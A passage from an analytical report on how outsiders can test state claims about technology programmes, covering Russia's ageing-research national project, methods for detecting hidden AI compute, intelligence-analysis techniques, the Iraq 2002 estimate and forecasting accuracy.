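| Long and Active Life | 369.6 | 284.2 | 284.7 |
| All 19 national projects listed | 5,891.8 | 6,440.3 | 6,603.2 |

Funding for the project over the three years totals 17.4 billion roubles, or about $230 million. That is less than 1 per cent of the reported budget of 2 trillion, and the project is the smallest of the 19 lines in every year. If spending stayed at 6 billion a year until 2030, the six-year total would be about 35 billion roubles, less than 2 per cent of the reported budget.

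Several things could explain part of the gap. The guide dates from 2024, and the government may have added money since. The larger figure may include private investment, or spending on drugs and factories that appears elsewhere in the budget. But private investment at the usual rate would not explain the whole gap. Областная газета (2025) put federal spending on all the national projects at over 40 trillion roubles by the end of 2030, with at least 13 trillion more from outside the budget. At that ratio, the state would still have to provide about 1.5 trillion of the 2 trillion.

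Some people may also confuse the project with Long and Active Life, a much larger project for ordinary medical care. ПРАЙМ's *На нацпроект "Продолжительная и активная жизнь" выделят 561 миллиард рублей* (2026) reported that Long and Active Life will receive more than 560 billion roubles in 2027–2029. But even together, the two projects have only about 956 billion roubles for 2025–2027. Until the government publishes a breakdown, there is no sound basis for treating 2 trillion roubles as the budget for research on ageing.

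The smaller figure would make the project easier to justify as a gamble, because under the same generous assumptions, the chance of success it needs to break even would fall from about 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 160,000. However, a project with so little money is also less likely to succeed.

### How much of it is for ageing

Ageing is only part of the project. A Russian summary, *Национальный проект «Новые технологии сбережения здоровья»*, divides it into five parts:

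- managing medical research and equipping clinics for trials
- developing new drugs and medical devices
- biomedical and cognitive technologies, including bioprinting
- regenerative and preventive medicine and healthy longevity
- producing more drugs and devices in Russia

Only the fourth of the five parts is mainly about ageing. It is meant to produce measures of biological age, five new technologies for active longevity and seven products made from living cells. If the five parts shared the money in the budget guide equally, this one would get about $15 million a year, but that is a guess because the guide's summary table has only one figure for the whole project. AI does not appear in the description of the five parts, so its share is unknown and may be very small.

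The project's main targets for 2030 are mostly industrial. Russia should make 40 per cent of the medical devices it buys and 80 per cent of its strategically important drugs, and reach 80 per cent "technological independence". None of the main targets measures ageing or length of life. According to NovaMedica (2025), when the project committee first met, in January 2025, it wanted to support methods of slowing cell ageing alongside treatments for cancer, heart attacks, pain, diabetes and lung disease.

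The project aims for half of its studies to end with a new product in use, a suspiciously high target. Only about 8 per cent of drugs that enter phase 1 trials are eventually approved. Devices have an easier path, but a manager could meet the target most easily by avoiding difficult research, and slowing human ageing is among the most difficult problems in medical research.

The Russian Science Foundation, a separate state fund, also pays for work on ageing. Its grants for this work have grown quickly from a very low base but remain small. It supported 43 projects in 2021–2025, up from seven in the previous five years, according to a count by Novaya Gazeta Europe that appears in The Moscow Times' *Russia Boosts Funding for Aging and Longevity Research as Putin Ponders Immortality* (2025). Spending rose from 21 million roubles to at least 172 million, or about $2 million over five years. The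 annual average is less than 0.1 per cent of the foundation's 2025 budget. Novaya Gazeta Europe also found that 34 of the grants dated from 2021 to 2023, before Putin announced the national project, so the project cannot have caused most of the increase.

These amounts fit a description by Bozrova, who called Putin's anti-ageing programme "modest".

### Lives, a drug and new organs

The project's best-known promise is to save 175,000 lives by 2030. To test it, an outsider would need to know how many people would have died without the project. Saving 175,000 lives over six years would mean about 29,000 fewer deaths a year, or 1.6 per cent of the roughly 1.8 million Russia records annually. The annual total can change by more than that for unrelated reasons, and the war in Ukraine makes the baseline even less certain. To Vima noted that 175,000 was also close to independent estimates of Russian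 military deaths when Putin announced the project.

Officials could claim success if deaths fell and blame something else if they rose. A better target would be specific to a named disease. For example, it could compare death rates within a month of a heart attack between patients who received a new treatment and similar patients who did not. Meeting that target would not show whether the treatment affects ageing.

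Deputy Prime Minister Golikova said Russia planned to begin producing an anti-ageing drug between 2028 and 2030. In April 2026 Denis Sekirinsky, the deputy science minister, described a candidate, a gene therapy that would block RAGE, a receptor (a protein that receives signals) found on many cells. He said that activating the receptor makes a cell age and that blocking it could keep the cell young. Officials have called the treatment a "vaccine against aging", although it would not train the immune system against an infection as ordinary vaccines do.

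Sekirinsky was describing a goal. In his reported remarks he mentioned no trial, and nothing he said would place the drug above level 3 or 4. A pill that blocks the same receptor, RAGE, failed to slow Alzheimer's disease in a large American trial in 2018. A gene therapy might still work against ageing, but the failure shows that a plausible theory about this receptor can be wrong in people.

Trial registers are a simple way to track the promise. Russia requires the Health Ministry's permission for a clinical trial and lists the trials it approves. A drug due to reach factories by 2030 through the normal process should have a first human trial in the register by about 2027, and larger trials soon after. So far the project's summary lists state support for clinical trials of eight new drugs for cancer, heart disease and other illnesses, but none for ageing.

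Golikova's promise could also be met by producing a drug that does not work. The evidence for a Russian drug that went on sale in 2030 would probably come from surrogate endpoints such as blood markers, because a trial measuring survival would take too long.

There is a little more to examine for replacement organs, which are also due by 2030. Russian scientists report that they have printed human cartilage and a mouse's thyroid gland. Cartilage is one of the easier tissues to print because it has no blood vessels. A mouse's thyroid weighs a few milligrams, while a human kidney weighs about 150 grams and needs a dense network of vessels to keep its cells alive. Printed kidneys are therefore at level 3 at most, with about four years left before the deadline.

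The mouse thyroid may predate the project. The Moscow company that Alexander Ostrovskiy founded reported printing one in 2015, nine years before Putin announced the project. If officials are counting that experiment, they are presenting earlier work as new progress.

Scientists are also trying to grow organs in small pigs, on a similar timetable. Some form of this is closer to use, since American surgeons began transplanting kidneys from genetically modified pigs into living patients in 2024. A similar Russian transplant by 2030 is quite possible, but it would repeat what others had done, and a few operations would fall far short of supplying everyone who needs an organ.

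### The Kremlin and its critic

When the Wall Street Journal asked about the project, the Kremlin's press service replied that work was under way on "a whole range of scientific programs in this field", with state support and many institutions taking part. That is almost certainly true, but it would be equally true if none of the work succeeded, so it is not evidence of results.

Ostrovskiy goes to the other extreme. "If there are no publications then there are no real results," he said, and he suggested treating the officials' statements as aspirations or even dreams. He knows the field, but he is abroad and may no longer see the best work.

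His rule is too strict for a project that the government launched in 2025, because a good experiment can easily take two or three years to reach a journal. Some results may also appear only in Russian journals or patents. However, the project's promises are for 2028 to 2030. If a drug will be in production by then, or surgeons will soon put an organ into patients, a record of animal studies should already exist. The lack of papers is therefore weak evidence against the project as a whole, but fairly strong evidence that it will miss its dates.

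Outside replication would help most with claims about basic biology. A foreign laboratory could test in mice whether blocking RAGE keeps cells young, and could do so within a few years. It would need the exact design of the gene therapy, which the Russian institute could publish without giving up a patent it had already filed.

### A circuit board and a rocket

A photograph is sometimes enough to check a claim. In June 2023 an Iranian admiral presented a circuit board at a naval university as a product of quantum computing that would help ships resist false navigation signals. People who saw the pictures recognised it as a ZedBoard, a development board that anyone could buy for about $600 and that contains conventional chips, not a quantum processor.

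The photograph could not disprove the whole claim. Some Iranian reports described the board as the product of a "quantum processing algorithm", and engineers can run software inspired by quantum physics on ordinary chips. Such software might help a ship navigate, but it would not require a quantum computer or be evidence of one. The claim was also unusually easy to check because the board was a commercial product with a familiar layout. By contrast, nobody could judge the inside of Aires Tide from a picture of its shell.

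Outsiders can be too sceptical as well. On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile. Many people in the West did not believe it, partly because the Soviet government often exaggerated. Less than six weeks later, the same type of rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit, and amateur radio operators around the world could hear its signal.

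The doubters had judged the government's reputation instead of asking what else the rocket could do if the claim were true. A rocket that could carry a heavy warhead to another continent could also launch a satellite, and Soviet scientists had already said publicly that they were planning to launch one.

The announcement was still misleading about the missile's readiness. The missile had flown thousands of kilometres, as claimed, but its dummy warhead had broken up on the way down, and the weapon did not enter service until about 1960. The Soviet Union had a prototype at about level 6 on the readiness scale and let the world think it was close to level 9. Someone who had checked range and readiness separately could have accepted the claimed range while doubting that the missile was ready for use.

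### What the checks cannot settle

The checks work best on claims about the past. A promise for 2030 cannot be proved false in 2026, however unlikely it is. An outsider can only check whether the earlier steps have happened on time, and a programme can sometimes skip a step. For example, Russia could meet its deadline for an anti-ageing drug by lowering its standards and approving the drug after a very small trial.

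Outsiders cannot measure what AI added to a project if only the project's managers have the records. For Aires Tide, they can only list the possible causes of the project's speed and say which figures would distinguish them. If the laboratories built a second vehicle in five months without prioritising it, special treatment and luck would become less likely explanations for the first one's speed. If they also had engineers design one by hand and print it on the same machine, the difference in time would directly measure AI's contribution.

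It is also hard to tell from a wrong figure why it is wrong. The seven in NNSA's announcement could come from exaggeration, a different baseline or a press officer's misunderstanding, and the published evidence is consistent with all three. One wrong number is a reason to check the agency's next claim more carefully, but it does not show that the programme is failing.

Secrecy is the greatest obstacle to checking a claim. For a medical project, missing papers and trials count against the claim, because researchers normally want to publish and regulators require records. For a weapon, a government may withhold its best results and publicise lesser ones, so a thin public record could mean that there is little to report or that the work is too valuable to reveal.

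## Judging programmes that are hidden

A state that keeps a programme secret still has to buy equipment, hire people and use electricity. Intelligence analysts look for observable signs of this activity, called indicators, and so do private researchers using satellite pictures and trade records. Most indicators also have innocent explanations, and a state that knows what analysts look for can hide or fake them.

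### What secret work leaves behind

| Indicator | What it can reveal | How a state can hide or fake it |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | The most computing the programme could do | Smuggling, front companies, false serial numbers |
| Electricity | Whether large computers or factories are running | A shared meter with a big industrial user, or a private generator |
| Buildings | Location, size and pace of construction | Underground sites, existing factories, empty decoys |
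| Purchases | What an organisation wants, and who supplies it | Secret contracts, misleading tenders |
| Recruitment | Which skills the programme lacks | Quiet transfers of staff, jobs with a cover story |
| Scientists' silence | Which subject has become sensitive | A steady supply of harmless papers |

The first three indicate how much AI a state could use, but not what the state uses it for, because a data centre used to design drugs looks much like one used to simulate missiles from the outside.

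Chips are fairly easy to count because few companies make them, but smuggling makes this harder. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. The central estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, so more than half of the central estimate is an inference about undetected smuggling.

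Trade records reveal routes better than quantities. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, enough for fewer than 450 chips at $30,000 each. Inspections can fail too. In written testimony to the House Science Committee, Gregory Allen cited a report that smugglers expecting an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines.

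Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs rows of cooling towers that look out of place on a fairly small building. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of a hundred chips is far below this limit and fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

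Military procurement notices are the main public source on how China's armed forces want to use AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals on command, surveillance and targeting that the armed forces published in 2023 and 2024. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) looked at how the military draws on civilian suppliers of AI. Individual notices can be specific, and one was for a DeepSeek-based system to control groups of unmanned vehicles, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Reuters (2025) found a dozen tenders that year that named DeepSeek and only one that named its rival Qwen.

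A tender shows that a unit wants something, but does not show that anyone has built it. The most sensitive projects presumably never appear on a public website. These notices also mostly concern command and intelligence, so they provide very little evidence about whether China designs weapons with AI.

Company ties are even weaker evidence. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) found that at least 88 of 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres had ties to the military, the defence industry or organisations under US sanctions. Strider sells this kind of intelligence, which is a reason to treat the count with caution. Even if the count is right, a company with a military customer may also build ordinary data centres.

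People are harder to hide than purchases because they talk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that a data centre depends on hardware sellers and air-conditioning technicians as well as AI researchers. Any of them could become a source. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests tracking hiring and payments for rented chips, protecting whistleblowers, and offering researchers fake illegal jobs to see who accepts. But it expects secret AI research to be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because it needs relatively few chips and leaves little other physical trace.

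AI may make human sources more valuable. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), on the CIA's website, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap and fill the world with false information, so a well-placed person will be worth more than another stream of data.

### The physicists who stopped publishing

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to his discovery that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. He found no response. He also noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that their work had become secret. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a bomb project.

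Flyorov was right, although the silence could also have arisen because many physicists had left their usual research to work on radar. But that should have reduced the number of papers across much of physics, whereas Flyorov saw that famous specialists had all stopped publishing on one promising subject. His letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on bomb research there.

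American physicists could have prevented the inference by continuing to publish minor results. The same silence would be weaker evidence of a hidden programme in AI today, because companies also withhold research to keep it from competitors. It would be stronger evidence if government specialists in, say, simulating explosions all stopped publishing at once.

### The chance of catching a secret AI project

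Koopmanschap and Barten are among several groups that have tried to estimate how much computing a state could hide. They started with 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They concluded that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

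A hidden programme may be hard to detect from its power use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. The largest reactors on aircraft carriers can produce that much electricity, so a state could perhaps power the site without using the public grid. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt limit for satellite detection rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

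A state could instead spread the chips over many small sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studied whether American electricity records would reveal them. A site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 households, day and night, whereas most businesses use far less power at night. Of 796 buildings with measured data, only six had a load that was both fairly high on average and this steady. Electricity companies already find smaller loads than this. To locate cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, British Columbia's state utility compared the power it sent out with the power metered, and eventually cut the thefts by more than 80 per cent.

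The harder case is a site hidden behind the meter of a large factory or office. Inspectors would have to visit possible hosts at random. If a network has *n* hidden sites and inspectors visit a share *f* of all possible hosts, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a state has one hidden site, inspectors who visit 3 per cent of the possible hosts have a 3 per cent chance of finding it. If it has 100, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Parshall calculated that training a very large model within two years would take about 20,000 H100s. Split into groups of 16, the chips would occupy 1,250 sites, and inspectors could reach a 95 per cent chance by visiting about one possible host in 400. If the state put all the chips in one place, they would draw 32 megawatts. Only around fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough power to disguise that,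 so inspectors could visit them all.

In many of Parshall's scenarios, the number of inspections is similar to the roughly 30,000 that American workplace-safety inspectors make each year. The calculation assumes that a treaty lets inspectors in, electricity companies cooperate, hidden sites draw their power from the grid, and inspectors recognise a hidden site when they enter the building. It would be of little use against a hostile state that refuses the first three conditions.

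The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the most optimistic estimate for its "Plan A", an imagined agreement between the United States and China. It expects the two governments to be able to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan. A secret project with the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Today 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 chips, less than a third of the million that Koopmanschap and Barten could not account for. However, Plan A assumes that both governments open their records and search competently.

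The AI Futures Project gives a secret project in this scenario less than a 10 per cent chance of winning. To win, the project would have to stay hidden and progress fast enough. A 50 per cent chance of staying hidden and a 15 per cent chance of being fast enough would multiply to 7.5 per cent, so the estimate is compatible with quite poor detection. A reader of the group's blog made another good objection, that China might sign the agreement mainly to slow America down, in which case a secret project could be worthwhile even if it never won.

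These estimates all concern training advanced AI. A laboratory that wanted an emulator for missile parts could need far fewer chips, and nobody has published a comparable estimate for finding such a laboratory.

### Testing a rival's models

Chinese companies publish many of their models, so anyone with enough computers can gather some evidence by testing them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this. CAISI (2026) found in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. In a later CAISI test of hacking skills, Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at such tasks.

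A published model shows the minimum its developer can do, because the developer may have a better one that it has not released. The government running the tests also has an interest in the result. When CAISI tested earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, the announcement from NIST, its parent agency, quoted the Commerce Secretary saying "American AI dominates". But other laboratories can download the same models and repeat the tests, so a large error would be hard to hide. The tests do not measure how well a state applies its models to drugs or weapons.

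### How far one piece of evidence should move an estimate

Analysts can combine such clues with Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a state has a new weapon, or odds of 1 to 9. The state then announces that it has one, which it would do 90 per cent of the time if it had the weapon and 50 per cent of the time if it did not. Later, sensors detect a test, which is twenty times more likely if the claim is true. A search then finds no factory. A state with the weapon could hide its factory 30 per cent of the time, while a state without the weapon would have none to find.

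| Evidence | Multiply the odds by | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Announcement | 1.8 | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| Observed test | 20 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| No factory found | 0.3 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |

The announcement barely changes the probability that the state has a weapon, because a bluffing state would often make it too. The test raises that probability a great deal, but only if the factor of twenty is about right. If the state could stage a convincing fake, and the test were only five times more likely with a real weapon than without one, the probability after the test would be 50 per cent instead of 80.

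If two agencies report the test from the same satellite picture, an analyst should apply the rule only once. Treating the reports as independent would mean multiplying by twenty twice and reaching 99 per cent.

### Infected meat or a military laboratory

Analysts often can't put numbers on their evidence. Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses for such cases. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and sets aside evidence that fits them all equally well. The analyst then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. People tend instead to collect support for the explanation they thought of first.

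The Soviet biological weapons programme shows which evidence is useful. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, while American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory.

| Evidence | Infected meat | Laboratory leak |
|---|---|---|
| Dozens of people died of anthrax | Fits | Fits |
| Officials were secretive | Fits | Fits |
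| Victims' bodies had the damage typical of inhaled anthrax | Fits badly | Fits |
| Most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory | Does not fit | Fits |

The first two rows don't help, because Soviet officials were secretive about most disasters. The other two are close to decisive, but foreigners lacked that evidence for over a decade. Two Russian pathologists had kept tissue samples from the victims. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. Meselson had earlier found the meat explanation plausible, but the map changed his mind.

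The leak was a small part of what the Soviet Union was hiding. After signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, it expanded its programme to tens of thousands of people, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation. The United States had accused Moscow of cheating, but it greatly underestimated the scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Satellites had been of limited use because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. A modern laboratory that used AI to design drugs would present the same problem.

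Experiments give only weak support to Heuer's method. Paul Lehner and colleagues found in 2008 that it made people with no background in intelligence less likely to favour their first guess, but did not do the same for experienced analysts. In 2018 David Mandel and colleagues tested 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had been trained in the method. The trained half were no more accurate, and their probabilities were less consistent with one another. Averaging several analysts' estimates, and correcting them so that the probabilities added up properly, helped much more.

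The method may still be useful as a record of why analysts reached a conclusion, which lets others find any mistakes. But a table can't supply an explanation that nobody thought of or correct a false report.

### Iraq in 2002

American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake about Iraq. In an October 2002 estimate, they stated that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" and that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had abandoned the nuclear programme in 1991.

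Several indicators had misled the analysts:

- **Purchases.** Iraq had tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for enriching uranium. Specialists at the Energy Department thought they were for artillery rockets, and were right.
- **A human source.** Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories rested on one defector, codenamed Curveball. American analysts had not been able to question him, and he had made the story up.
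- **Satellite pictures.** Analysts saw more activity at suspected chemical sites. A presidential commission later found that the United States had also been photographing those sites more often, so it would have seen more lorries even if nothing had changed.

Saddam Hussein had hidden a large nuclear project before the 1991 war, so analysts tended to treat missing evidence as a sign of good concealment. By that reasoning, no inspection could count against the theory that Iraq had weapons, because finding none would also confirm it. United Nations inspectors made more than 700 inspections in the months before the 2003 invasion and found no stockpiles. That should have considerably lowered analysts' estimate of the chance that Iraq had them, even if Iraq was good at hiding things.

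In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Robert Jervis argued that better analysis would not have produced the right answer about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Given Iraq's record and odd behaviour, a careful analyst could still have thought that it probably had some. The intelligence agencies' mistake was to be far too certain. Similarly, a state's long record of secrecy can raise suspicion about an AI laboratory that contains nothing unusual.

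### What "likely" means

The Iraq estimate stated several judgements as facts. Wording was already a problem in 1951, when an American estimate described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

American agencies now have a standard scale:

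| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, the rating for the imaginary state in the earlier example rose from "very unlikely" to the border of "very likely" when sensors detected the test. Analysts are also supposed to state separately how good their evidence is. A 55 per cent estimate based on ten reliable sources is less likely to change than the same estimate based on one.

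The scale helps only if readers know it. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues found in 2019 that people understood the terms better when the numbers appeared beside them in the sentence. When Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded the forecasts from a large tournament to seven categories like these, the forecasts became less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. An analyst who means 70 per cent should probably write "70 per cent".

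### Panels and forecasting contests

Combining several people's answers is one of the more reliable ways to improve an estimate. In the IDEA method, each member of a panel studies the question and makes an estimate, the group discusses its reasons, and members then revise their estimates privately. The final estimate is the average of the revised ones. *USG Role in Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop that used this method to judge whether the US government would lead a project to build advanced AI. Six professional forecasters and five policy experts took part, and the organisers gave them a reference class of earlier inventions. Averaging cancels errors that differ between members but not errors they share, so it would not have helped with Curveball if every member had believed him.

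Contests can show who forecasts well. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so the score penalises overconfidence heavily. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won a tournament that the US intelligence agencies' research arm ran from 2011 to 2015. The project found that less than an hour of training in probability made volunteers 6 to 11 per cent more accurate. Working in teams also helped, and the best forecasters tended to stay the best from year to year.

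Supporters often add that these volunteers beat professional analysts with secret information by about 30 per cent. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin examined this claim in 2022 and found that much of the difference could come from how each side combined its forecasts. Mandel and Alan Barnes checked more than 1,500 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them accurate overall and, if anything, too cautious.

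AI has quickly caught up with professional forecasters. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from about 20 points in spring 2025.

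An AI system can therefore give a small research group forecasts of nearly professional quality and update hundreds of them a day, which could be very useful for watching tenders, shipments and job advertisements. But contest questions are answered publicly within months, while the existence of a secret state laboratory may stay unknown for decades, as it did with Biopreparat. Neither people nor machines therefore get the feedback needed to tell how well they judge such questions. A state can also publish false information for an AI system to read.

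One way to judge a hidden programme is to forecast related events that will become public. A panel can't soon find out whether a state is designing a new missile with AI, but it can forecast whether satellite images will show a new test stand by next June. If people who believe the programme exists keep getting such forecasts wrong, others should trust them less on whether it exists.

### The physicists and the laser shield

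Physics can also limit what a hidden programme might have achieved. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, which aimed to protect the United States from nuclear missiles. Some of its most ambitious plans relied on lasers and particle beams, known as directed-energy weapons. The American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, set up a panel to examine these weapons. Its members had access to secret information and heard from the programme's scientists, but they published their reasoning in 1987 for anyone to check.

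The panel compared the power and beam quality each weapon would need with what laboratories had achieved. Every candidate had to improve by a factor of at least 100. The panel estimated that just learning whether such weapons could work would take ten years or more of intensive research. Officials in the programme called this too pessimistic.

Later events supported the panel's caution. The programme ended under that name in 1993 without deploying a laser or a particle beam. In February 2010 a laser aboard a Boeing 747 destroyed a missile in flight, but Defense Secretary Robert Gates had already said a useful version would need to be 20 to 30 times as powerful. The government soon cancelled the airborne laser project. Lasers have since become practical against drones a few kilometres away, which are much easier targets.

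The panel succeeded partly because it asked a narrow question. It did not assess interceptors that destroy a warhead by hitting it, which the United States later deployed. The panel's access to the programme's own data also helped. Outsiders don't have such data for a hidden programme, but they can still work out what a weapon would require, because a rival's laser obeys the same physics.

The Pentagon had satellite pictures of the buildings at a Soviet laser site at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan, and had described the site as a possible weapon against satellites. In 1989 the Soviet government let in a group of Americans that included the physicist Frank von Hippel. The lasers they saw were far too weak to destroy a satellite.
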